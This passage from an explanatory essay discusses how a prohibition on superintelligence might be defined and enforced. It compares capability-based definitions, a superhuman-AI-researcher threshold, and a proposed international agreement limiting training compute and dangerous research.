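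A ban on superintelligence depends on how the term is defined. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition, describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description works well for the public, but a court would struggle to apply it, because a developer could defend nearly any system by pointing to a few tasks at which some people are still better. AI abilities also improve unevenly, so a system could be far beyond human experts in programming, persuasion and biology for years before it met the definition.

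Larsen and colleagues use a narrower concept, the superhuman AI researcher, because they expect such a system to build the more capable ones. A ban starting at this point would take effect earlier and require far fewer tests. It would also prohibit something many companies want to sell, and it would depend on measuring research ability, which is difficult.

A definition based on what a finished system can do also requires somebody to build a system before anyone can tell whether it is superintelligent, and people who want a ban fear that building it could itself be fatal. With most capability thresholds, a company that discovers late that its model has crossed one has to add safeguards. With superintelligence, a late discovery might be useless, so the law has to forbid some earlier step.

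*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a binding agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The agreement would limit the scale of training runs, measured in FLOP, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

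The two restrictions depend on each other, because a training run at the limit would produce a more capable model each year as researchers found more efficient methods. Limiting research would slow this, but the law would have to distinguish research that advances AI from research that does not. Dean and Larsen found this distinction hard to make for a single company that keeps records of every job. Under an international agreement, inspectors might have to make it in a foreign data centre, where the government disputes their reading of the records.
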